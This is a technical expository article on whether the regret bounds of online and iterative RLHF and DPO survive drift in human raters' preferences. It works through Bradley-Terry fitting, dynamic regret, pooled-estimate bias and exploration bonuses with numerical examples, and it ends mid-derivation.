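# Fixed preference oracles in the regret guarantees of online and iterative RLHF

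## What a preference oracle is and what a regret bound promises

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Raters choose the better of two responses to the same prompt, and the developer trains the model to give more responses of the kind they chose. In offline RLHF the developer collects all the comparisons before training begins, while in online RLHF the developer alternates between collecting comparisons and training, so raters judge the output of successively newer models. Theorists who study the online version work out how many comparisons a learner needs to come within a stated distance of the best attainable model. Almost all of this work assumes that the raters' preferences stay the same throughout.

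*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes the online loop as T rounds of m comparisons each, for a total of mT. At the start of each round, the learner uses all the data so far to update two policies. A policy is a rule, here a language model, that assigns a probability to every possible response. The learner then draws m prompts and samples one response to each prompt from each policy. A rater chooses the better response in each pair, and the learner adds these choices to the data. Xiong and colleagues note that two well-known projects ran this process weekly, so the labels in one dataset can easily be months apart.

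### The oracle and the Bradley-Terry model

The theory replaces the raters with a preference oracle. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a function P that takes a prompt x and two responses, a¹ and a², and returns a number between 0 and 1. Each query produces a label that favours a¹ with probability P(x, a¹, a²). If that probability is 0.62, about 62 of 100 independent queries on the same prompt and pair favour a¹. The probability combines disagreement between raters with the inconsistency of any single rater and does not separate the two.

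Most papers add some structure. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that every response has a numerical reward r*(x, a) and that only the difference in reward matters:

P(x, a¹, a²) = σ(r*(x, a¹) − r*(x, a²)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

If two responses have rewards of 0.8 and 0.3, the difference is 0.5, so the first beats the second with probability σ(0.5), or about 62%. Xiong and colleagues restrict rewards to between 0 and 1, so the largest possible difference is 1, and no response can beat another more than about 73% of the time.

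A reward function ranks all responses in a single order. Ye and colleagues object that human preferences need not follow one, especially when the labels come from several groups. Suppose a third of the raters rank three responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3, and no reward function can represent this cycle. A general preference model can, because it uses only P and no reward. Ye and colleagues also point out that fitted Bradley-Terry models predict only about 70% of labels correctly in practice. This is weaker evidence than the cycles, because even a correct model would score 70% if raters split 70 to 30 on every pair.

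### Fitting the reward and updating the policy

To estimate the reward from labels, the learner picks the parameters θ that make the observed labels most probable. With y = 1 when the rater chose a¹ and y = 0 otherwise, maximum-likelihood fitting maximises

ℓ(θ) = Σ { y log σ(r_θ(x, a¹) − r_θ(x, a²)) + (1 − y) log σ(r_θ(x, a²) − r_θ(x, a¹)) }.

If a¹ wins 62 of 100 comparisons with a², the best-fitting reward difference is ln(62/38), or 0.49. The sum weights all comparisons collected so far equally, so the result is a pooled estimate that does not depend on the order in which the labels were collected.

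How precisely labels can estimate a reward depends on the slope of σ. Near a reward difference of zero, the slope is 0.25, and a small change in reward noticeably changes the win rate. Differences of 5 and 6 give win rates of 99.3% and 99.8%, and it takes a great many labels to tell these apart. The slope constant κ (γ in Xiong and colleagues' notation) is the smallest slope over the reward differences that the theorem allows. Required sample sizes grow as κ shrinks.

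With a reward in hand, the learner could choose the highest-scoring response every time. Developers avoid this because the fitted reward is reliable only near the data, and they penalise distance from the model they started with, the reference policy π₀. The KL-regularised objective is

J(π) = E[r*(x, a)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and the KL strength τ sets the price of moving away. (Xiong and colleagues write η for this weight, Ye and colleagues 1/η.) The maximiser has a closed form. It reweights the reference policy exponentially by reward:

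π*(a | x) ∝ π₀(a | x) · exp(r*(x, a)/τ).

Suppose the reference policy gives two responses with equal probability, and their rewards are 0.8 and 0.3 as before. At τ = 0.1, the value Xiong and colleagues used in their experiments, the optimal policy gives the better response 99.3% of the time. If the two rewards are then swapped, the oracle's probability of preferring that response falls only from 62% to 38%, but the optimal policy's probability of giving it falls from 99.3% to 0.7%. A modest drift in raters' preferences can therefore almost completely reverse the optimal policy.

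### From total regret to a number of comparisons

There are two customary ways to state how well a learner does. Sample complexity is, in the definition of Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, the smallest number of samples that guarantees, with high probability, an error below a chosen threshold ε. Regret adds up the shortfall along the way:

Reg(T) = Σ (J(π*) − J(π_t)), summed over rounds t = 1 to T.

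*Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) explains that sample complexity weights every comparison equally, whereas regret gives more weight to comparisons between worse options. A developer who pays raters per label cares mostly about the number of comparisons, but theorists often prove a regret bound and convert it into a sample complexity bound.

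If a theorem gives Reg(T) ≤ C√T, the average shortfall per round is at most C/√T, which is at most ε once T reaches C²/ε². With C = 10 and one comparison per round, guaranteeing an average shortfall of at most 0.1 takes 10,000 comparisons, and 0.05 takes 40,000. Bounds that grow faster with T require more comparisons. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) proves regret of order T^((β+1)/(β+2)), where β is a positive setting that balances reward against distribution shift. At β = 1 the exponent is 2/3, and halving the average shortfall takes eight times as many comparisons instead of four.

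A developer wants one good model, but the guarantee is an average over T models. At least one round must be as good as the average. Xiong and colleagues use this fact in the proof of their iterative theorem, with a validation set to pick out the round. Alternatively, the learner can choose one of its T models at random, and the expected error of that choice equals the average.

Both arguments need J to be the same function in every round. If preferences change, a policy from round 300 may have been excellent then but poor now, so a low average shortfall no longer implies that any of the T policies is currently good. The sample-complexity claim therefore relies on the fixed preference oracle twice, first in the regret bound and again in inferring a good policy from low regret. A proof that extended only the regret bound to changing preferences would not justify that inference.

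### How the fixed oracle became notation

The assumption comes from an older problem, the dueling bandit, which Yue and Joachims studied in 2009. In each round, a learner picks two of K options, called arms, and sees which one wins. The survey by Busa-Fekete and colleagues represents the win probabilities as a single table q with entries q(i, j) and assumes that these distributions are "stationary and independent" across rounds.

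*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes the work that followed. In 2020, Novoseller and colleagues gave the first online guarantees for learning from comparisons of whole trajectories, by adapting a dueling-bandit algorithm to problems in which actions change the state of an environment. Later work replaced small tables of states with general function classes. For language models, states are largely unnecessary again, because the prompt is a context and the entire response is one action. The problem is then a contextual dueling bandit, to which Xiong and colleagues add the KL penalty.

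Over time, papers stopped stating that the oracle is fixed and began to imply it by leaving out a time subscript. Xiong and colleagues assume one parameter vector θ* with r*(x, a) = ⟨θ*, φ(x, a)⟩, the inner product of θ* with a list of features φ. Ye and colleagues assume one function P*. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) uses an oracle P_r indexed by one reward r. None of these symbols has a subscript t, although the policies beside them do. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, the field's two standard assumptions are that the reward is bounded and that the true reward or feedback model belongs to the class that the learner searches. The second implies constancy over time, since it refers to one true model. Kleine Buening and Saha (2022) study changing preferences in *ANACONDA*, so they have to write out the classical case as P₁ = … = P_T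 = P.

Since the prompt x can be any context, it could include the date, and one function P would then cover every label even while preferences change. The regret guarantees still would not apply, because Xiong and colleagues and Ye and colleagues both draw prompts from a single distribution in every round, whereas the distribution of dated prompts changes over time. A learner in March cannot sample a prompt dated June, so it has no data on the contexts it will meet then.

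### Where drift comes from

Preference drift is any change over time in the oracle's probabilities, and at least three things can cause it.

The same raters' preferences may change over time. *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gupta, 2021) gives the example of a recommendation system whose users want different videos at different hours and seasons. A rater who has read a thousand chatbot answers may likewise tire of a style they liked at first. Such changes are probably gradual, and records of the labelling operation don't show them directly.

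The pool of raters may change even if no individual's preferences do. Suppose one group prefers response A to B 90% of the time and another group does so 30% of the time. In an even mix of the two, the probability that A is preferred is 60%. If the first group shrinks to a fifth of the pool, that probability falls to 42% and the majority preference reverses. Here the developer can often find the cause in its own staffing records. It must also choose whether to serve the earlier or the later mix, because the choice can't be determined from the data.

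The instructions to raters may also change. A new guideline to favour the shorter of two correct answers can flip many preference probabilities at once, on a date the developer knows exactly. Labels collected before that date reflect criteria the developer no longer uses.

To a theorem all of this looks alike, namely as a sequence of oracles P₁, P₂, …, P_T in place of one P. Saha and Gupta measure the movement of such a sequence in two ways. The number of switches S counts the rounds in which anything changes at all. The total variation V adds up the sizes of the changes, taking in each round only the largest change in any pair:

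V = Σ max |P_t(a, b) − P_{t−1}(a, b)|, with the maximum over all pairs (a, b) and the sum over t = 2 to T.

A made-up sequence with three responses and six rounds shows how they work.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| A beats C | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| B beats C | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
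| Largest change | – | 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0 |

The probabilities change at the start of rounds 3, 4 and 5, so S = 3 and V = 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.25 = 0.45. A single jump of 0.3 gives S = 1 and V = 0.3, while the same movement spread over 300 rounds in steps of 0.001 gives S = 300 and the same V. S is therefore the natural measure for a new set of instructions, and V for slowly shifting taste.

Neither measure reflects whether the change matters. A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option more than half the time. In the table, A is the winner through round 4 and B from round 5, so the winner switches only once, while the preference probabilities switch three times. Some theorems use the number of winner switches instead, and S could mean either count unless the author specifies. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) instead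 sets a budget for the accumulated deviation of several feedback sources from an ideal oracle.

### Static and dynamic regret

If the oracle changes between rounds, the definition of regret depends on which benchmark the learner is compared with. Let δ_t(a, b) = P_t(a, b) − 1/2 be the margin by which a beats b in round t, and suppose the learner compares a_t with b_t. Its loss in that round against a benchmark arm c is (δ_t(c, a_t) + δ_t(c, b_t))/2. Static regret sums this loss over all rounds against the best single arm in hindsight, which is the c that makes the total largest. Dynamic regret sums it against the best arm of each round, which Kleine Buening and Saha take to be the Condorcet winner of P_t. When the oracle is fixed, they also measure static regret against its Condorcet winner, instead of the best arm in hindsight, so the two kinds of regret are equal.

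A learner that compares A with itself in all six rounds of the table has zero static regret, because A is the best fixed arm. Its dynamic regret is 0.2, because B would have beaten A by a margin of 0.1 in each of the last two rounds. If the probabilities of round 6 then persist, static regret stays at zero through round 11, while dynamic regret grows to 0.7. Static regret reflects a change in preferences only once the new preferences have lasted long enough to outweigh the old ones.

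Dynamic regret is the stricter standard, and no learner can meet it if preferences can change without limit. Kleine Buening and Saha observe that, whatever pair the learner picks, an adversary can choose preferences in every round under which that pair loses by a fixed amount. Bounds on dynamic regret therefore depend on S, V or a related measure of change. The bound that Saha and Gupta prove for their algorithm DEX3.S is one example.

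### A false premise or a useless benchmark

A regret guarantee that assumes fixed preferences can fail when preferences drift. Dueling-bandit algorithms of the kind that Busa-Fekete and colleagues survey count the wins for each pair and put a confidence interval around the observed frequency. After 1,000 comparisons of A and B, the standard 95% interval from Hoeffding's inequality is the frequency plus or minus 0.043. Suppose A wins with probability 0.8 in the first 500 comparisons and 0.4 in the rest. The pooled frequency will be near 0.6, so the interval will run from about 0.56 to 0.64 and contain neither true probability. The algorithm then ranks A above B with high confidence, although current raters prefer B. Using the interval to infer the current preference requires all 1,000 labels to share one probability, so under drift any regret bound that relies on this inference is no longer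 proved. The algorithm may still do tolerably well in a given case, but the bound doesn't guarantee it.

In other cases the bound still holds, but the benchmark is no longer worth matching. Saha and Gupta prove a static regret bound of order √(KT), up to logarithmic factors, for any sequence of preference matrices, even one chosen by an adversary, so it holds however preferences drift. But the bound compares the learner with a fixed arm, or equivalently with the best mixture of arms for the average of all the matrices, and they call competing with a fixed arm a "modest goal". In the table, the average probability that A beats B is 0.58, so the averaged preferences favour A even when raters have moved to B. Kleine Buening and Saha give a starker example with two arms, in which the first always wins during the first half of the rounds and always loses during the second. Over 1,000 rounds, a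 learner that plays one arm throughout has a static regret of zero and a dynamic regret of 250.

The KL-regularised objective behaves the same way. If rewards vary by round, the best fixed policy in hindsight is the one that is optimal for the time-averaged reward. If the two responses from the earlier example, with rewards 0.8 and 0.3, swap rewards halfway through, both average 0.55, so the reweighting has no effect and the best fixed policy is the reference policy π₀. A learner that never trained would then have zero static regret. At τ = 0.1, it would also fall short of the optimal policy for that round by 0.18 in every round, where the full range of rewards is 1.

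## Iterative DPO with a linear reward

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a language model on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward. It inverts the closed form of the optimal policy, so that the reward equals τ log(π(a | x)/π₀(a | x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one reward is subtracted from another, so the model itself can replace the reward in the likelihood of the labels. For a comparison with winner a⁺ and loser a⁻, DPO minimises

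−log σ( τ log(π(a⁺ | x)/π₀(a⁺ | x)) − τ log(π(a⁻ | x)/π₀(a⁻ | x)) ).

Iterative DPO repeats this training in every round of the online loop. In their main experiment, Xiong and colleagues ran three rounds, each time restarting from the original model and training on all the comparisons collected so far. The retrained model is therefore a pooled estimate, and any bias in the pooling directly affects its behaviour. Their theorems cover an idealised version of this loop, with exact maximum-likelihood fitting and exact optimisation.

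### The main agent and the enhancer

The theorems assume the Bradley-Terry model with the linear reward ⟨θ*, φ(x, a)⟩, where φ lists d features. The learner knows φ and has to estimate θ*. Feature vectors have length at most 1, and θ* has length at most B. The slope constant κ = 1/(2 + exp(−B) + exp(B)) is the slope of the logistic function at a reward difference of B. For B = 1, κ is 0.197.

The first of the two policies that generate responses, called the main agent, would be optimal if the pooled estimate θ_t were correct. The second, which Xiong and colleagues call the enhancer, is chosen to make the comparisons informative. The guarantee applies only to the main agent, so the enhancer can give poor answers.

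To say what "informative" means, let z = φ(x, a¹) − φ(x, a²) be the difference in features between the two responses. The label depends on the features only through z. The learner keeps a matrix of the differences it has tried so far,

Σ = λI + Σᵢ zᵢzᵢᵀ,

where λ is a small positive constant. Its uncertainty about a new difference v is √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v), written ‖v‖ with the subscript Σ⁻¹. With a single feature and n past comparisons at z = 1, this is about 1/√n. For a direction that the learner has never tried, it is as large as ‖v‖/√λ. The enhancer picks the policy whose responses differ from the main agent's in the most uncertain way, with one restriction: τ times its KL divergence from the main agent may not exceed a multiple of the uncertainty it explores.

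Neural networks have no such formula for uncertainty, as Xiong and colleagues acknowledge, so developers use substitutes. They take the second response from an earlier checkpoint, change the sampling temperature, or draw several responses and keep the one a reward model scores highest. The theorems do not cover these substitutes.

### What Theorems 2 and 3 guarantee

Theorem 2 covers the simpler case in which the enhancer is just a fixed reference policy. The learner then does no deliberate exploration and needs an existing dataset that already covers the kinds of responses the optimal policy would give. A constant C_cov measures how far the dataset falls short of this. When the old comparisons are about as numerous as the new ones, the number of labels that suffices is of order

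(d² + d·C_cov²)/(κ²ε²).

Xiong and colleagues consider that proportion realistic, because Meta's Llama 2 project combined about 1.5 million open-source comparisons with 1.4 million new ones. But the open-source comparisons enter the same pooled estimate as the new ones, so Theorem 2 assumes that the people who labelled them, whenever they did so, had the same θ* as the developer's own raters.

Theorem 3 needs no earlier data, because the enhancer explores. It sets the batch size at m = d/(κ²ε²) and the number of rounds T at the smallest n for which n ≥ d log n. With high probability, at least one round t₀ then satisfies, up to constants,

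J(π*) − J(π_t₀) ≤ ε − τ · E[KL(π* ‖ π_t₀)].

The total number of labels, mT, is of order d²/(κ²ε²), up to logarithmic factors. With one comparison per round instead of a batch, a similar argument gives regret of order d√T/κ.

The rule for T, taken literally, gives one round, because log 1 = 0 makes n = 1 satisfy the inequality for any d. The proof requires the non-trivial solution, the point beyond which the inequality always holds, which is 36 for d = 10. The table shows the theorem's requirements when B = 1 and all constants are dropped.

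| Features d | Accuracy ε | Labels per batch | Batches | Total labels | Time at one batch a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 25,900 | 36 | 930,000 | 8 months |
| 10 | 0.05 | 103,500 | 36 | 3.7 million | 8 months |
| 100 | 0.1 | 258,700 | 648 | 168 million | 12 years |

The theorem is stated in terms of batches, not calendar time, so a developer with more raters could finish sooner. At one batch a week, roughly the pace Xiong and colleagues report from practice, a single θ* must describe the raters for about eight months even in the smallest case.

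Their experiments do not test this requirement, because a frozen reward model supplied the labels. Offline DPO with 77,000 labels reached an average reward of 2.15 under that model, while a version that collected 52,000 of its 77,000 labels online reached 2.67. This is good evidence that online collection helps when the oracle is fixed.

### Following θ* through the proof

The proof begins with an identity. Because the main agent's policy is optimal for the estimated reward, it can fall short only through errors in that estimate:

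J(π*) − J(π_t) = E⟨θ_t − θ*, φ(x, π_t) − φ(x, π*)⟩ − τ · E[KL(π* ‖ π_t)],

where φ(x, π) is the average feature vector of the responses that π gives to x. Only the gap between the main agent's typical response and the optimal one matters, and errors in other directions cost nothing. The identity holds for any θ*. If preferences drift, one can substitute the θ* of the current round, together with the policy that is optimal for it, and the identity remains exact.

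By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the first term is at most the estimation error ‖θ_t − θ*‖_Σ times the uncertainty about the feature gap between π_t and π*.

A confidence set around the pooled estimate controls the estimation error. Xiong and colleagues take the bound from earlier work on logistic bandits and offline RLHF. With probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ_t − θ*‖_Σ ≤ C · √((d + log(1/δ))/κ² + λB²).

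With one feature and n comparisons at z = 1, this gives an error of about C/(κ√n). This bound requires a fixed oracle. The residual of a label is y − σ(⟨θ*, z⟩), the outcome minus its predicted probability. If all labels come from the same θ*, the residuals at θ* have mean zero and largely cancel in the sum, so the estimate must be close to θ*. If the older labels come from a different parameter, their residuals at the current θ* have a non-zero mean and add up with every label instead of cancelling, so the bound no longer holds for the current θ*.

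The uncertainty factor is also awkward because it involves π*, which the learner has never seen. The enhancer solves this by picking the most uncertain policy from a set that Xiong and colleagues show always contains π*. The uncertainty about π* is therefore no larger than the uncertainty about the enhancer, whose responses the learner does sample. However, the proof that the set contains π* uses the same confidence bound. After a drift, the policy that is optimal for current raters may lie outside the set, and the enhancer is then not guaranteed to explore in the direction of that policy.

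The next step is a counting argument called the elliptical potential lemma. Every comparison in an uncertain direction increases the determinant of Σ by a noticeable factor, and the determinant cannot grow faster than a known rate, so high uncertainty must become rare. With d = 10 and λ = 1, at most 228 comparisons can have an uncertainty above 0.5 when the learner makes them, however long the sequence. The argument does not use the labels, so it holds under any amount of drift in the raters' preferences, and even if they answer at random.

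The last step finds the good round t₀, in which the uncertainty about the gap to the enhancer is at most a moderate constant. Such a round exists because the uncertainties have a bounded sum. Larger batches reduce the estimation error to about √(d/(κ²m)), which equals ε for the batch size in the theorem.

If the raters' preferences drift, there is still a round t₀ with low uncertainty. By then the learner has tried all the relevant directions, and its matrix Σ correctly reflects this. But what it learned in those directions is no longer guaranteed to be true of its current raters.

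Other proofs share this dependence. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025), for example, analyses an algorithm without exploration bonuses, but its proof still uses a confidence set that sums errors relative to a single reward R* over all past comparisons.

### The bias of the pooled estimate

It is possible to work out where the pooled estimate goes instead. Maximum likelihood chooses the θ for which the residuals, each multiplied by its feature difference, sum to zero. Suppose label i came from a parameter θᵢ that may differ from label to label. With many labels, the estimate settles near the value θ̄ that solves

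Σᵢ ( σ(⟨θᵢ, zᵢ⟩) − σ(⟨θ̄, zᵢ⟩) ) zᵢ = 0.

Each difference between two values of σ equals a slope sᵢ, which lies between κ and 1/4, times the difference between their arguments. Writing H for the sum of sᵢzᵢzᵢᵀ and θ_t for the current parameter, one can rearrange the equation to give the bias:

θ̄ − θ_t = H⁻¹ Σᵢ sᵢzᵢzᵢᵀ(θᵢ − θ_t).

The estimate is a weighted average of every parameter the raters have had, and the weights do not depend on the age of the labels. Collecting more labels in the same proportions does not reduce the bias. If the learner makes every comparison ten times, H and the sum both grow tenfold, so the bias stays the same while the confidence set shrinks around θ̄, a parameter the raters may never have had.

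With several features, the averaging weights are matrices, and the average can fall outside the range of the raters' own values. Suppose the features are thoroughness and friendliness. Early raters care about neither, while later raters give thoroughness a weight of 0.5 and still ignore friendliness. The early comparisons set a thorough, friendly response against a plain one, and the raters split evenly. The later comparisons vary only thoroughness, and the thorough response wins 62% of the time. The only parameter that fits both sets gives thoroughness 0.5 and friendliness −0.5, so the learner infers a dislike of friendliness that no rater had.

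*Regret Bounds for Generalized Linear Bandits under Parameter Drift* (2021) studies a closely related model, in which the expected outcome in round t is μ(⟨x_t, θ*_t⟩) and the parameter θ*_t can change between rounds. If μ is the logistic function and x_t is a feature difference, this is the linear Bradley-Terry model with drift. The paper still estimates the parameter by maximum likelihood, but modifies the method, for example by giving old labels less weight.

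### One switch in the middle of collection

The simplest case has one feature and two responses. Response A has a reward of 1 and response B has a reward of 0, so A wins 73.1% of comparisons. After 1,000 labels the rewards swap, and A wins 26.9% of later comparisons. The reference policy gives the two responses equally often, and τ = 0.1. The table shows the pooled estimate after the swap. The last column is the shortfall in the KL-regularised objective relative to the optimal policy for the new preferences.

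| New labels | Pooled win rate of A | Estimated reward difference | Policy gives A | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 1.00 | over 99.9% | 1.00 |
| 250 | 63.9% | 0.57 | 99.7% | 0.99 |
| 500 | 57.7% | 0.31 | 96% | 0.94 |
| 750 | 53.3% | 0.13 | 79% | 0.74 |
| 1,000 | 50.0% | 0.00 | 50% | 0.43 |
| 2,000 | 42.3% | −0.31 | 4% | 0.03 |

The estimate changes sides only after 1,000 new labels, as many as it had before the switch. A switch halfway through collection therefore leaves it on the wrong side for the whole second half, however large the dataset is. On the 36-week schedule of Theorem 3, a switch after week 18 would leave the learner with the wrong estimate until the end. The average shortfall over the second half is about 0.85, so total regret grows in proportion to the number of labels, whereas under the guarantee it would grow with the square root of that number.

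The estimate takes longer to change sides if the reversal is milder. If A won 40% of the later comparisons instead of 26.9%, the change would take 2,310 new labels. In general, if A wins a fraction p of the first n comparisons and a fraction q of the later ones, with p above one half and q below it, the change takes n(p − ½)/(½ − q) new labels.

The confidence bound does not reveal how wrong the estimate is. With C = 1, the bound on the estimation error after 500 new labels is 1/(0.197 × √1,500), or 0.13. The actual error is 1.31, because the estimated difference is 0.31 and the true difference is −1.

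These figures count only comparisons of A with B, which the learner may seldom make. Once it is confident in A, the main agent gives A almost every time, and little uncertainty remains for the enhancer to explore. If only one sampled pair in ten compares A with B, collecting 1,000 informative labels takes 10,000 comparisons. Rarely revisiting settled questions reduces the number of labels needed under a fixed oracle, but it delays the discovery that the answer has changed after a switch.

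*PEARL* (2026) proves a related result for a system with many users, some of whom reverse their preferences at a time T₀. A policy that stops learning keeps choosing what is now the worst option for those users, so its regret grows linearly after T₀. The pooled learner keeps learning and eventually recovers, but its recovery time is proportional to the length of its history, so it also incurs linear regret if the switch happens midway through data collection.

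### Choosing a round with old validation labels

Theorem 3 does not identify the good round, so the learner uses the validation set to find it, and one might hope that this step would detect the damage from drift.

Selecting a model on a validation set fails if the validation labels are old. Suppose the developer collected 200 validation comparisons of A and B before the switch, and A won about 146 of them. Suppose collection then continued long enough for the latest models to prefer B. The early models score higher than the late ones on the validation set, so the developer releases a model that current raters dislike, even though the learner had already adapted to the switch. A validation set with equal numbers of labels from before and after the switch is no better, because A and B each win half of the comparisons and the developer can't use the set to distinguish the models.

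Fresh validation labels repair the ranking, and the developer needs fairly few of them. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 1,450 labels per model are enough to estimate the win rate of each of 36 models against the reference policy to within 0.05, with 95% confidence for all of them at once. That is roughly 52,000 labels in total, or two ordinary batches.

Even so, a developer can use a fresh validation set only to choose among existing models. When the switch comes midway through collection, none of the 36 models in the example gives B more often than A. Fresh labels would show that raters prefer the untrained reference policy to nearly all of them, but the developer would still have no good model to release.

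This problem could not arise in Xiong and colleagues' experiments, because the same frozen reward model labelled the training data and selected the final models.

### How small a drift is harmless

A defender of the theorem can reply that no assumption holds exactly, and that small changes in preferences should do only a little harm. For some tasks, preferences do not drift at all. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (Xiong, Shi and colleagues, 2024) extends the two-agent method to models that solve mathematics problems over several turns with a code interpreter. Its regret bound again assumes a single utility function, fitted to all past comparisons. In the experiments, a response wins if its final answer is correct, and correct answers do not change over time. Over three rounds, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model on GSM8K, a set of school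 mathematics problems, rose from 77.5% to 83.9%.

With human taste, the reply holds for any single pair that raters have compared many times. If the reward difference has always been within ν of its current value, the pooled estimate is also within ν of that value, apart from sampling error. The KL penalty then limits the shortfall to ν²/(8τ). At τ = 0.1, a drift of 0.1 causes a shortfall of at most 0.0125, well below an ε of 0.1.

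The theorem promises more than this. It covers responses that raters have rarely or never compared, whose rewards the learner infers through shared features, and the friendliness example shows how drift in one feature can corrupt the estimate of another. Suppose that, for every past comparison, the reward difference has moved by at most ν since the rater judged it. Applying the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality to the formula for the bias gives

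‖θ̄ − θ_t‖_Σ ≤ ν · √(n/(4κ)),

where n is the number of labels. The sampling error in the same norm is about √d/κ and does not grow with n. For the bias to stay below it through all mT labels of Theorem 3, the drift must satisfy

ν ≤ 2ε · √(κ/T).

With κ = 0.197, T = 36 and ε = 0.1, the limit on drift is 0.015. If raters were once evenly split on a pair, their preference may then shift to at most 50.4%. T grows roughly in proportion to d, so the tolerable drift shrinks roughly as ε/√d. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. A larger drift may well do no damage in a particular case, but this argument no longer rules damage out.

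*Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Linear Bandits via Misspecification Reductions* (2026) treats drift in a similar way for learners that observe rewards directly. It converts a linear bandit with a moving parameter into one with a fixed parameter and a slightly wrong model, so known results on model error apply.

A developer would find it very hard to check that its raters stay within the limit. To detect a change from 50% to 50.4% on one pair, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, it would need about 290,000 labels on that pair in each of two periods. The collection in Theorem 3 totals 930,000 labels.

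Greater accuracy makes the condition harder to meet. Halving ε halves the tolerable drift and quadruples the number of labels needed. If the developer's raters still produce 25,900 labels a week, collection takes 144 weeks instead of 36, so the tolerable drift per week falls to an eighth of what it was.

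## Exploration bonuses and logarithmic regret

In Theorem 3 of Xiong and colleagues, the learner needs an enhancer, which is impractical for a neural network, and the number of labels grows as 1/ε². Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO) and related methods replace the enhancer with an extra term in the DPO loss. A separate line of work, which began in 2024, uses the KL penalty to reduce the growth in labels from 1/ε² to 1/ε and total regret from order √T to order log T.

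### An optimistic term in the DPO loss

Optimism is a standard way to explore. The learner picks a reward function that fits the labels reasonably well and under which it could score very highly, then acts as if that function were correct. Either the function is right and the learner does well, or it is wrong and the learner can find the error from the next comparisons.

With a KL penalty, there is a formula for how well the learner could do. If the reward were r, the best attainable value of the KL-regularised objective would be

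W(r) = τ · E_x[ log E_{a∼π₀} exp(r(x, a)/τ) ].

An optimistic learner picks the r that maximises ℓ(r) + α·W(r), where ℓ is the log-likelihood of the labels and α is the weight on optimism. Adding a constant to every reward would raise W without changing ℓ, so the learner also has to fix the overall level, for instance by requiring that the reference policy's own responses have an average reward of zero. Substituting DPO's expression for the reward then turns W(r) into −τ·E[log π(ã | x)] plus a constant, where ã is a response sampled from π₀. The learner therefore minimises

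DPO loss + ατ · E[log π(ã | x)].

The new term is small when the model gives low probability to the reference policy's usual answers. If raters have already compared those answers, their labels keep the model's probabilities about the same. Otherwise, probability moves towards responses that nobody has judged yet.

XPO (Xie et al., 2024) and value-incentivised preference optimisation (Cen et al., 2024) take a similar approach to exploration. In *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025) describe their training objectives as "optimistically biased optimization targets". These methods are attractive in practice because the developer needs only samples, not a formula for uncertainty. However, the label count does not improve. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison of algorithms, XPO needs on the order of d log N/ε² samples, the rate that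 corresponds to √T regret. Here N is the number of functions in the class that the learner searches, and d measures the complexity of that class.

The optimistic term has less effect on pairs that raters have compared often. Suppose π₀ gives two responses equal probability and raters have compared them n times. The term then shifts the fitted reward difference by at most about α/(2sn), where s is the slope of the logistic function at that difference. With s = 0.2 and 1,000 comparisons, the shift is at most 0.0025α. The shift widens the difference, because a larger gap between two responses raises the best attainable value. If raters later change their minds about the pair, the term does not lead the learner to re-examine it and slightly favours the old winner.

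### Bonuses that shrink with use

An older form of optimism adds a bonus to the reward estimate itself. KL-UCB, the algorithm of Zhao and colleagues, fits a reward R̂ to all past data by least squares in every round and samples from the policy proportional to π₀ · exp((R̂ + b)/τ). The bonus is

b(x, a) = min{1, c · U(x, a)}.

Here U is the largest amount by which two candidate rewards can differ on this response, relative to how much they differ on the past data. If every response has its own reward, U is about 1/√n after n trials of that response, so the bonus depends only on the number of trials. With a linear reward, U is at most ‖φ‖ in the Σ⁻¹ norm, which is the uncertainty that Xiong and colleagues use.

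In the usual analysis, if R̂ + b is at least the true reward R* for every response, the shortfall in each round is at most twice the average bonus. Bonuses of order 1/√t add up to order √T over T rounds. For example, the sum of 1/√t over a million rounds is about 2,000. Zhao and colleagues point out that this argument drops the KL terms partway through, as if this were an ordinary bandit problem. Keeping them gives a much smaller regret bound.

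### Why the KL penalty makes the loss quadratic

Let π̂ be the policy that is optimal for an estimate R̂. Under R̂ it achieves W(R̂). Replacing R̂ by the true reward R* changes the policy's average reward but not its KL penalty, so its true value is W(R̂) + E[R* − R̂], with the average taken over responses from π̂. The best policy achieves W(R*), so

J(π*) − J(π̂) = W(R*) − W(R̂) − E_π̂[R* − R̂].

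The slope of W with respect to the reward of one response is the probability that the optimal policy gives that response. This makes W(R̂) + E_π̂[R* − R̂] the tangent to W at R̂, evaluated at R*, and the shortfall is the gap between the curve and its tangent. A smooth curve leaves its tangent in proportion to the square of the distance. Taylor's theorem gives

J(π*) − J(π̂) = (1/2τ) · E_x[ Var(R̂ − R*) ],

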